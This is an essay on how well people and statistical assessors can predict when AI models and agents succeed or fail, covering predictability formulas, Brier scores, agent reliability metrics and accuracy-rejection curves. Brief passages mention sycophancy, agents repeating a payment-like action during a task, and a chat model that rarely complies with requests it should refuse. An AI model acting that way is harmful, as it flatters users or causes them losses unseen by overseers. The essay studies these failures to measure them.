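A few very confident mistakes can produce an average like this, as the player on that results page shows. The player was nearly certain about 13 questions and right about ten of them. The other three account for 60% of the player's total loss and raise the average to 1.23. Without them, the player would have beaten the 50% strategy. So Carlini's averages don't establish that most players would have done better by answering 50% every time. Players also chose to take part, and Carlini was interested in questions that reveal surprising strengths and weaknesses, which makes the game harder than guessing about everyday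 requests. The game does show how much overconfidence about what a model can do can worsen a player's score.

Recognising a wrong answer after reading it ought to be easier than predicting it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could judge answers they had read. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and, in the basic version of the experiment, the model's ordinary explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to their answers. Users don't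 normally see these numbers.

One can measure discrimination by picking a right answer and a wrong answer at random and checking which got the higher confidence. After reading the explanation, participants had higher confidence in the right answer in 59% to 60% of such pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs.

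The participants were also overconfident, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions to include many on which the models were unsure. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, so participants who expected an ordinary mix would have overestimated them. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

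People also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging answers about it.

### Newer models and agents

The language models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and are now far behind the best. Carlini warns visitors to his site that current models probably behave very differently from GPT-4 at launch. The *Nature* study left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, and leading models now do both. A model that can use a calculator should be able to add 3,913 and 92. But trusting long explanations is a human tendency, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to disappear as models improve.

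More recent experiments suggest that people still form mistaken expectations. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote instructions to give a chatbot a certain character and predicted which traits would result. They showed some foresight, since their predictions correlated positively with the measured traits, but they overestimated desirable traits such as empathy and underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. The researchers measured the traits from activity inside the model, which is not quite the same as observing its behavior in conversation.

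With agents, users must foresee a sequence of actions. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) followed first-time users through simple tasks. Most completed the tasks, but the agents often behaved in ways that did not match the users' ideas of how agents work. The agents gave few clear signs in advance, so users formed those ideas after seeing the results. Many felt that everything depended on getting the first instruction right, and some wrote very detailed instructions to keep the agent from doing the wrong thing.

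People can also misjudge whether an AI is worth using when there is little doubt that it will be correct. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), one group predicted how much time and effort 24 simple tasks, such as naming five Olympic medallists, would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did the tasks. The first group overestimated how much the chatbot would help.

More accurate expectations of an AI tool may not change how people use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compared people who saw an AI tool fail on easy tasks with people who saw it fail on hard ones. It found some evidence that the pattern of errors affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but no significant overall effect on how much they relied on it.

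None of these four experiments repeats the earlier question-by-question predictions with a current model, so the 60% rate at which people could tell right answers from wrong ones may not apply to a 2026 model. The rate could now be higher, because models fail less often on questions that people find easy, or lower, because the remaining errors tend to be on questions that few people can check.

### Can people learn to predict AI systems?

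All these findings may partly reflect how little chance the participants had to learn. The lunar-lander students spent about an hour in the laboratory, and Vafa's respondents saw one answer before revising each judgement. With more practice or better information, people might form a more accurate *mental model* of a system. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this as an understanding of what the system can do, what it can't, and where its errors begin.

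There is good evidence that people can predict an algorithm's behaviour when they understand its objective. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found that people whose idea of an algorithm fully matched its real objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, while those with a close but incomplete match reached 90%. Participants rarely had difficulty applying a correct idea. Finding one was harder, and depended on whether the algorithm was "available, compact and aligned", meaning roughly that it used a concept people already had, could hold in mind as one idea, and applied in the same way as the algorithm. When an algorithm met all three conditions, 61% of participants arrived at a close or complete match, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not.

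Language models meet these conditions poorly. A system that solves hard problems but fails at some easy ones does not match any single idea people already have. This suggests that training will work best for systems that have a narrow job and fail in a simple pattern, such as a car that has trouble only in fog.

The lunar-lander result on skill is only weak evidence against training, because the students practised flying, not predicting, and got no feedback on their predictions. Kandul and colleagues say the effect of training needs its own experiment. What people learn from practice also depends on what they are rewarded for. *Measuring User's Mental Models* describes a 2023 experiment that paid people for predicting an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions. Someone could learn to predict that accuracy perfectly without knowing which questions the AI will miss.

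Giving people better information has also had mixed results. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The change is easy to make, since the developer only has to turn a number into a few words. But the person is then mostly repeating the model's forecast of its own accuracy, and can be no better informed than that forecast.

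Participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so a warning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find a better one. The same warning could help someone who can investigate further, such as a doctor who can order another test.

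Explanations of how an AI reached its result are the best-known form of extra information. According to Haag (2026), the evidence on whether these explanations improve people's decisions is inconsistent. Haag's paper, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies.

Developers could also make the systems themselves easier to predict. The *Nature* study by Zhou and colleagues recommends training models so that their errors fall on questions people find hard, and so that they decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. This may help because, according to *Effects of Generative AI Errors*, users need fewer examples to learn what a tool can do when it behaves as they already expect. However, developers have usually done the opposite, penalising answers that hedge and rewarding high scores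 on difficult tests.

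## How can predictability be defined as a number?

In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues define a system's *unpredictability* as the lowest average error that any predictor in a chosen group can achieve when forecasting the system's outcomes. Unpredictability is 0 if some predictor in the group can say with certainty, before each task, whether the system will succeed.

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

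*Q* = min over *f* in *F* of E[*S*(*f*(*i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- *i* is a task, *s* is the AI system and *u* is the user.
- *v* is the outcome, for example 1 if the system succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails.
- *f* is a predictor, which takes a description of the task, the system and the user and returns a probability of success.
- *S* is the rule that scores the forecast against the outcome. With the Brier score, it is (*f* − *v*)².
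- E is the average over a population of cases, such as all the requests that one person sends to one language model.
- *F* is the family of predictors under consideration, such as everyone in a company or every formula of a certain type. It comes with a budget, which limits the data, computing power, time or facts about each case that a predictor may use.
- "min" means that only the best predictor in the family counts.

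The formula does not include the system's output, so the predictor must forecast it before seeing it. Zhou and colleagues also describe a variant in which the predictor sees the output first, as when a person reads an answer before deciding whether to trust it.

Two imaginary agents illustrate the formula. Agent X always succeeds at short tasks and always fails at long ones, and half of its tasks are short. Agent Y has a 70% chance of success at every task, short or long.

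### Randomness that no predictor can remove

No predictor can score 0 on agent Y. Suppose a forecaster has worked out that Y succeeds 70% of the time and therefore gives every task a 70% chance. When Y succeeds, the error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and when it fails, the error is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The expected Brier score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Any other forecast does worse. Saying 60% or 80% every time gives an expected score of 0.22, and saying 100% gives 0.30. Y's unpredictability is therefore 0.21 for any family that includes this forecaster, however much data or computing power the other members have. Zhou and colleagues do the same calculation for a biased coin. With log loss instead of the Brier score, Y's unpredictability is about 0.61.

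The 0.21 measures irreducible uncertainty. In general, if a system has a chance *p* of success at every task, the lowest possible Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a system that succeeds half the time, 0.09 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 for one that always succeeds. It is also 0 for one that always fails, so a system can have low unpredictability and still perform badly.

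If nothing about a system is random, some program could predict its outcomes perfectly, so its unpredictability is 0 for the family of all possible programs. For example, some program could perfectly predict whether the step-counting program described earlier will print a number above 100, so the unpredictability of that outcome is 0 for this family. It is above 0 for people with ten seconds and no computer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding a perfect predictor would often be intractable, so they include a budget.

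The amount of irreducible uncertainty also depends on how much the predictor knows about each case. For example, the variation in the Feynman answers is irreducible for a user but not for an operator who can see the whole batch of requests. Anything missing from the description of the case counts as randomness in the formula, even if somebody else knows it.

### How the score depends on the predictor

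Someone who knows only that agent X succeeds half the time can do no better than say 50% for every task, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who also knows that X fails at long tasks, and can see how long each task is, scores 0. X's unpredictability is therefore 0.25 for a family of predictors that ignore task length, and 0 for a family that includes one that uses it. (Some of the imaginary self-driving cars described earlier likewise become predictable only when the predictor may use a second fact about the road.)

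Zhou and colleagues give an example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents had to reach rewards in a virtual arena. A forecaster who knew only the overall success rate would have had a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176. A statistical model that also used three facts about the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, scored 0.154. Adding every other recorded fact about the task lowered the score only to 0.148.

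Nobody knows whether 0.148 was the lowest score possible, because a test measures only the predictors that somebody tried, while the formula refers to the best one in the family. A low score on enough new cases is good evidence that a system is predictable, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is unpredictable, because someone may later find a pattern that earlier predictors missed. For example, agent X would have seemed as random as a coin flip before anyone thought of looking at task length.

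### When the predictors are people

The family can also consist of people, which makes human anticipation a special case of the formula. Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, who asked ordinary people to forecast when an AI would succeed. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as always answering 50%, while a calibrated predictor scored about 0.15. People distrusted the AI after one mistake on a question that seemed easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard question. They then tended to give it every task or none.

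The 0.25 is an average over the participants, but the formula takes the minimum. Suppose ten people use agent X and only one has noticed that it fails at long tasks. That person scores 0 and the other nine score 0.25, so the average is 0.225. X's unpredictability for the group is the minimum, 0, so X counts as perfectly predictable even though nine of its users can't predict it at all. Anyone who wants to know how well a typical user can foresee failures should report the average, or treat each user as a separate family and report the spread.

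It is also hard to say what counts as a human prediction. In the *Nature* study described earlier, people's ratings of difficulty predicted a model's success well, yet people often accepted its wrong answers. A simple formula that turns these ratings into probabilities might therefore predict better than the people who supplied them. People would then count as good predictors of the model only if they could use the formula instead of relying on their own judgement.

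Zhou and colleagues' definition therefore settles part of the dispute over whether to define predictability by human anticipation or by statistical criteria. A patient who calls a diagnostic system unpredictable and a developer who calls it predictable can both be right, because they have different predictors in mind. A tester can measure both claims on the same scale. But the formula gives no reason to prefer one predictor to another, so a law that requires predictability would still have to specify whose forecasts count.

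The formula also does not settle the disagreement over what people should be able to foresee. Zhou and colleagues apply it to outcomes such as success and safety. Someone who thinks predictability means foreseeing what a system will do could apply it to the exact output instead, but most language models would then score badly with almost any predictor.

### Judging whether a score is good

Zhou and colleagues also use a simpler measure, the share of cases in which the best predictor correctly predicts whether the system will succeed. This share is 100% for agent X if the predictor is given the task length. It is 70% for agent Y, since the best strategy is to predict "success" every time.

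They illustrate this measure with the complaint-routing example. They give a predictability of 20% to a system that picks one of the five departments at random and is therefore right 20% of the time. This appears to be a mistake, because someone who always predicts that the system will choose the wrong department will be correct 80% of the time. They also give 70% to the system that sends every complaint to the same department and is right 15% of the time, although the same prediction would be correct 85% of the time.

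The corrected figures show a weakness of the measure. A predictor can guess correctly 80% of the time without knowing which complaints will reach the right department. The Brier score has a similar problem, as the example of rolling a six showed.

Weather forecasters express the comparison with someone who knows only the average as a single figure:

Improvement = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of always stating the average)

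Knowing the task length improves predictions by 100% for agent X (1 − 0/0.25) but by 0% for agent Y (1 − 0.21/0.21). In the Animal-AI Olympics, the improvement was about 38% (1 − 0.154/0.248) for the model that used three facts about the task.

### Consistency and stated confidence

Rabanser and colleagues instead define predictability as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They ran every task five times with each agent. Once the agent had finished, they asked it to rate its confidence that its solution was correct, from 0 to 100. They then calculated the following scores, which all range from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

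- *Outcome consistency* is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, as described earlier.
- *Calibration* is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success. To find the gap, the researchers sort the tasks into groups with similar stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. Larger groups count for more. Suppose an agent states 90% on 50 tasks and gets 60% of them right, and states 50% on another 50 and gets 50% right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, the average gap is 0.15, and the score is 0.85.
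- *Discrimination* is again the share of success–failure pairs in which the success got the higher confidence.
- *Brier-based predictability* is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues use this as their overall score for predictability.

Suppose that agent X states 50% confidence after every task and agent Y states 70%. The table compares them on all the measures.

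| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Calibration of stated confidence | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination of stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brier-based predictability | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Unpredictability if the predictor knows only the accuracy | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Unpredictability if the predictor also knows the task length | 0 | 0.21 |

(The discrimination scores follow the usual convention of counting ties as half. In Rabanser and colleagues' formula as printed, ties count as 0, so both agents would score 0.)

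Y scores slightly higher than X on the Brier-based predictability metric, but only because its success rate is further from 50%. Anyone who knows the task length can predict X's results perfectly, while nobody can predict Y's individual results. The metric doesn't reflect this difference because both agents state their own average success rate as their confidence on every task, so neither agent's confidence helps the user tell which tasks went wrong.

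For the same reason, the metric can rise when an agent becomes more accurate but no better at recognising its failures. An agent that always states its true success rate scores 0.79 if that rate is 70%, and 0.91 if it is 90%. Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly independent. They accept that reliability could be separated from accuracy in other ways.

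Outcome consistency separates the two agents much better in this example, but only because X's failures follow a visible pattern. X would still score 1 if its failures followed no visible pattern.

Running each task five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because an unreliable agent will sometimes succeed or fail all five times by luck. Agent Y's true score is 0.16, but its measured score would average about 0.33. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 but would average 0.20.

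Zhou and colleagues' formula can also describe the Brier-based metric. In this case, the family of predictors contains only the agent itself, which makes its forecast after finishing the task. If the agent reports low confidence, a user can still decide whether to check a written report, but the warning comes too late if the agent has already refunded the wrong customer.

Rabanser and colleagues defend their choice on practical grounds. Users of commercial models can't see their internal calculations, training a separate predictor requires records of past successes and failures, and having a second model judge each result adds cost and delay. They conclude that asking the agent is the only method ordinary users have. But users can also record which tasks succeeded. For agent X, a few short tasks and a few long ones would be enough to suggest the pattern.

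An agent's stated confidence can be a much worse guide than such a record. The last of the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the scores from this research, succeeds at 16.7% of its tasks. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, largely because it fails at most tasks every time. Its Brier-based predictability is only 0.43, but it would have scored 0.75 by stating 50% confidence every time. A person who knew only its success rate, and gave every task a 16.7% chance of success, would score 0.86.

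### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks to test models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set, GAIA, has 165 general tasks that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. In the other, τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as changing a booking. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

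Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a summary by the software company causaLens of an earlier version of the study with 14 models, reports that accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers calculate overall reliability, which is the average of the scores for consistency, Brier-based predictability and robustness. The robustness score is itself the average of three measures. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of these, coping with technical faults and coping with changed data formats, so those two could hardly rise further. The gains of 0.21 in accuracy and 0.03 in reliability are also not directly comparable, because the two scales measure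 different things.

The separate scores are more informative. Outcome consistency remained low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever the model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their results vary more between runs.

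Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had confidence that distinguished successes from failures better than chance, and only modestly so. With only 26 tasks, a few unusual results can change these scores considerably.

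A model can therefore become better at estimating how often it succeeds without becoming better at recognising which tasks it got wrong. A manager deciding how many staff should check an agent's work mainly needs an estimate of how often the agent succeeds, while an employee deciding whether to check a particular refund needs to know how likely the agent is to have got that refund wrong.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses measures from this research but doesn't combine them into one score. This seems wise, since a high score for coping with faults could hide a low score for consistency. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

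### Choices that the formulas leave to people

These numbers depend on which outcome is being predicted. Agent Y has a 70% chance of finishing a task, but if it never reveals a customer's personal data, its unpredictability for that outcome is 0. Errors in recording the outcome also affect the numbers. If graders mark a random tenth of agent X's results wrongly, even a predictor who knows the task length can do no better than a Brier score of 0.09. Similarly, when Rabanser and colleagues removed the airline tasks with known errors, predictability improved more than any other part of reliability, because agents had seemed overconfident when they were right and the answer key was wrong.

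The choice of predictor should depend on who will use the forecast. If a supervisor has to stop an agent before it makes a mistake, the supervisor's own forecasts matter. A low score achieved by the developer's best statistician helps little unless the supervisor receives the statistician's forecasts in time.

The budget matters even for something as simple as task length, meaning the time a human expert would need. Zhou and colleagues describe research on programming and cybersecurity tasks in which agents' success rates fell smoothly as tasks got longer. Real agents therefore fall somewhere between X and Y, and task length would improve a forecast without making it certain. But a user who can't do the task may not know how long an expert would take. A company could ask experts to estimate the time for every request, though this might cost more than checking the agent's work.

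Finally, somebody has to choose the population of cases. If 90% of agent X's tasks are short instead of 50%, the agent itself is unchanged, but its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, and its unpredictability for someone who doesn't know the task length falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Its calibration score falls from 1 to 0.6, because it still states 50% every time. A developer can therefore make an agent look more predictable by testing it mostly on short tasks, which will mislead a customer whose tasks are longer.

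None of the formulas determines how low unpredictability must be to be acceptable, and Zhou and colleagues list this as an open question. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin. Otherwise, a bank that wants to use an agent could look at the results and then choose a minimum that the agent has already met.

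## How is predictability related to accuracy?

A system's past accuracy can itself serve as a forecast. If a system is right in a share *a* of cases, someone who knows only this share does best to give every case a probability of *a*. By the same calculation as for agent Y, the expected Brier score is

*a*(1 − *a*)

The score is 0.234 for a system that is right 62.5% of the time and 0.0099 for one that is right 99% of the time, so outcomes become easier to predict as accuracy approaches 100%. The same happens as accuracy approaches zero, since a system that is right 1% of the time also scores 0.0099.

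For agent Y, this score measured irreducible uncertainty. But the formula also holds when nothing about the system is random, because the score then reflects how little the forecaster knows. Someone who can tell easy cases from hard ones will do better. If that person knows the true chance of success *p* in each case, the expected score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which works out as

Best Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) − (variance of *p*)

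The variance measures how much the chance of success differs from case to case. In the X-ray example, Ben knew the chance was 90% for sharp images and 60% for blurred ones. The variance was 0.0225, so his score was 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.165.

Accuracy therefore limits how unpredictable a system can be for anyone who knows the success rate. At 99% accuracy, the best score is between 0 and 0.0099. At 62.5%, it can be anywhere between 0 and 0.234, depending on whether the failures follow a pattern the forecaster can see.

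### Six cars with the same accuracy

Zhou and colleagues imagine six self-driving cars that all have an average performance of 62.5%, but only some fail in a pattern a passenger can use. A simpler example with two cars shows how much this matters.

Suppose that roads come in eight equally common grades, from straight to very winding. One car completes every journey on the four straightest grades, half its journeys on the next two, and none on the two most winding, so it completes 62.5% of journeys overall. Another car has a 62.5% chance of completing a journey, whatever the grade.

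A passenger who knows only the average scores 0.234 on both cars. Adding a map and a record of past journeys lowers the score to 0.0625 for the first car, because only the two middle grades remain uncertain, but leaves it at 0.234 for the second.

The first car's owner can also use the pattern to prevent failures. If the owner keeps the car to the four straightest grades of road, it makes half of the journeys and completes all of them. Allowing the next two grades as well lets it make 75% of the journeys, of which it completes 83%. Restricting the second car by type of road will not raise its success rate above 62.5%.

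### The operating region

The roads on which the owner lets the first car drive are its operating region, which Zhou and colleagues call a validity envelope. They define it as the largest set of cases that meets two conditions:

- the average success rate in the set is at least some minimum ω;
- the average error of the forecasts in the set is at most some maximum σ.

Because both conditions apply to averages, the definition can include cases where the system is certain to fail. If ω is 70% and σ is 0.1, the first car's region can contain seven of the eight grades. Across those seven, the car's success rate is 71% and the Brier score is 0.071, so the region meets both conditions even though the car never arrives on one of the grades.

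Zhou and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which accepts a case only if its own predicted chance of success reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 70%, the car would keep only the four straightest grades. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average success rate in the region will be at least as high as the threshold.

### The accuracy-rejection curve

For a language model, nobody can draw the operating region on a map of roads. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, instead let an assessor decide which questions the model should answer. (Some of them also worked on *Predictable artificial intelligence*.) An accuracy-rejection curve shows how well this works. To draw one, a tester does the following:

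1. The assessor estimates, for each question, the chance that the model will answer it correctly.
2. The tester sorts the questions by this estimate and calculates the model's accuracy on all of them.
3. The tester rejects the question with the lowest estimate and recalculates the accuracy on the rest.
4. The tester repeats this until no questions are left, and plots the accuracy at each step against the share of questions rejected.

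Suppose two models, C and D, each answer ten questions, ranked by the assessor's confidence from highest to lowest. Model C gets only the first four and the sixth right. Model D gets all but the third, sixth and eighth right.

| Questions kept | Model C right | Model C accuracy | Model D right | Model D accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 7 | 70% |
| 8 | 5 | 63% | 5 | 63% |
| 7 | 5 | 71% | 5 | 71% |
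| 6 | 5 | 83% | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |

Model D is more accurate overall. But a user who needs at least 80% accuracy can give Model C six of the ten questions and Model D only five. A user who needs 90% can give Model C four and Model D two. Model D is better for a user who needs only 70%, because that user can give it all ten.

Pacchiardi and colleagues define a model's *predictably valid region* as the largest share of questions it can answer while maintaining a given accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this region covers 60% of the questions for Model C and 50% for Model D. In their own, similar illustration, one system is more accurate overall, but the other can answer more questions if the user tolerates errors in 20% of the answers.

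The area under the whole curve, another common summary, averages over every rejection rate, including many that a particular user would never choose. A hospital that must have 95% accuracy learns more from the size of the region at that level.

### What PredictaBoard found

*PredictaBoard* is a public test that evaluates a language model and an assessor as a pair. It includes recorded results from 41 language models on two sets of questions, so researchers can work on better assessors without running the models again. The first set, MMLU-Pro, contains difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on one part of it and tested them on another. The second set, BIG-Bench Hard, contains mostly reasoning puzzles. The assessors saw none of these puzzles in training, so this set tests them under distribution shift.

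The simple baseline assessors turned the text of each question into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) that represents its content, and used those numbers to predict whether the model would succeed. According to the PredictaBoard website, the best pairs did well on MMLU-Pro when the required accuracy was 80%. At 90% and above, the predictably valid region shrank sharply because the assessors had trouble anticipating failures. The regions were even smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, where different pairs performed best. An assessor that works well on familiar questions may therefore be a poor choice for new ones.

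The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy, as it does for Models C and D. Which pair is most predictable therefore depends on that level, and a developer who reports only the 80% level may hide a poor result at 95%.

The best pairs always included a model with high average accuracy, partly because of how the measure is defined. A model that gets 85% of the questions right can answer all of them and still meet the 80% level, even if its assessor is no better than chance. The size of the region therefore reflects both accuracy and predictability. That is useful for choosing a system, but finding out whether the failures follow a pattern requires a separate measure of discrimination.

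### Do more accurate models fail more predictably?

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes an assessor that provides such a measure for 15 language models. The table shows four of these models, using results that Zhou and colleagues reproduce. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the Brier score for predictions based only on the model's accuracy.

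| Model | Accuracy | Discrimination on familiar tasks | Discrimination on unseen tasks | Score from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10.2% | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.092 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.4% | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.205 |
| OpenAI o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.132 |

Babbage-002 appears easiest to predict in the last column only because it nearly always fails. The assessor was worse at telling this model's successes from its failures than it was for the other three models.

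Discrimination rises with accuracy up to GPT-4o, which has the highest discrimination of the 15 models in both columns, then falls for o1, the most accurate model. This may be because o1 rarely fails at obviously demanding tasks, so its errors have less visible causes, but data from one assessor and 15 models can't establish that. The results still show that developers can't assume that improving a model's accuracy will make its remaining failures easier to foresee. Similarly, agents' accuracy has risen faster than their reliability.

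There is still a reason to expect very weak systems to be hard to predict. To know when the complaint-routing system that always chooses the same department will be right, an assessor must work out whether each complaint belongs there, which means solving much of the routing problem that the system ignores. Zhou and colleagues conclude more generally that the assessor has to learn whatever the system has failed to learn about its task. This is also a reason to doubt that developers can make a system's success predictable by keeping the system simple.

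### Should predictability come before performance?

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers and users should give predictability priority over performance. They also make the weaker claim that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems is preferable, which hardly anyone would dispute. The stronger claim depends on what people can realistically hope for from general-purpose AI:

1. Nobody can write a complete specification of what such a system should do, so nobody can prove that it always does it.
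2. An average success rate is too coarse, because a user needs to know about the case at hand.
3. A system does not have to work everywhere to be useful. A car that can't cope with fog is still worth having if its owner knows this and leaves it at home on foggy days.
4. Researchers should therefore aim for systems whose successes people can anticipate, even if those systems sometimes fail.

Zhou and colleagues note that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so they judge systems on accuracy and predictability together. A system that always fails has no operating region at any useful level of accuracy, however good the forecasts are.

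In the Animal-AI Olympics, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest plotting agents by accuracy and predictability, and say that Juohmaru could be preferred on that basis. But a plot can only rule out agents that another agent beats on both measures. Neither of these two beats the other on both, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy a given gain in predictability is worth.

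Rejecting cases also has a cost. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), a study of automatic marking, treats the accuracy-rejection curve as a trade-off between accuracy and human effort, since people have to mark whatever the program does not. The cost determines where to set the threshold. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *c* and a rejected question cost *r*. Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of success is above

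(*c* − *r*) / (1 + *c*)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 9 and a rejection loses none, an answer should be accepted only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If each rejection loses 0.5 points, this threshold falls to 85%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this way of balancing errors against rejections to work by Chow in 1970.

The penalties for mistakes and rejected questions can also determine which model is better. If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and rejecting a question has no penalty, Models C and D are equally useful, each worth 4 at best. If mistakes do twice as much harm, Model C is still worth 4, by answering only its four safest questions, while Model D is worth 2. If each rejected question also carries a penalty of 0.5, both models are worth 1. With any larger rejection penalty, Model D is more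 useful, by answering every question.

Rejecting requests that a model is likely to fail can sometimes remove many errors while losing few correct answers. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small assessor predicted whether versions of GPT-3 would correctly reformat pieces of data. Rejecting every request with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 requests, the models alone would have got about 552 right and 448 wrong. With the assessor, about 544 right answers and 242 wrong ones remained, which raised accuracy from 55.2% to 69.2% on the requests that were not rejected. About 4% of the rejected requests would have succeeded, so the assessor somewhat underestimated their chance of success. A higher threshold would have removed more of the remaining errors, but also more of the right answers.

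A more accurate system may do less harm, but a less accurate one can do less still if people can predict its errors and correct them. Suppose one system misreads 10 scans in 1,000, with no visible pattern. Another misreads the 100 that are blurred. If doctors trust both systems completely, the second does ten times as much damage. But if a radiologist reads the blurred scans instead and gets 3% of them wrong, the errors fall from 100 to 3, fewer than the first system's 10. The same radiologist would catch few of the first system's errors, because 100 scans chosen at random would include only about one of them.

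So the more predictable system is the better choice only if somebody acts on the forecast and handles the rejected cases better than the AI would. In this example, the two systems break even if the radiologist gets 10% of the blurred scans wrong. A clinic with no radiologist should choose the more accurate system. Users may also fail to notice the pattern, and then a model that is better on every question can still do worse in use, as the calculus example showed.

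### Rare and severe failures

Average accuracy counts every failure equally. Two customer-service agents can both succeed 99% of the time, even if one fails by asking a customer to call back and the other by sending a stranger the customer's bank details. A test can also record a success when something has gone wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) graded each agent run twice, once for whether the agent completed its task and once for seven kinds of failure along the way. An agent could complete its task and still fail the second check, for example by repeating an action that took effect twice. If that action were a payment, the customer would have paid double and the task would still count as done.

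Accuracy also groups failures that are easy to notice with failures that are not. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) separates answers that a grader could not evaluate, for instance because the model ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, from complete answers that were wrong. A user can see that an answer stops in the middle, but a complete wrong answer has no such visible sign. The developer can often prevent cut-off answers by allowing more space. When the models in one of the paper's comparisons could write up to 8,192 tokens, none of 300 attempts at mathematics questions was cut off.

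Some failures are so rare that they barely affect the average. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a chat model that, on one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, so the model would get a perfect score. Ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. Someone who predicted a safe response every time would have an almost perfect Brier score but would miss every failure.

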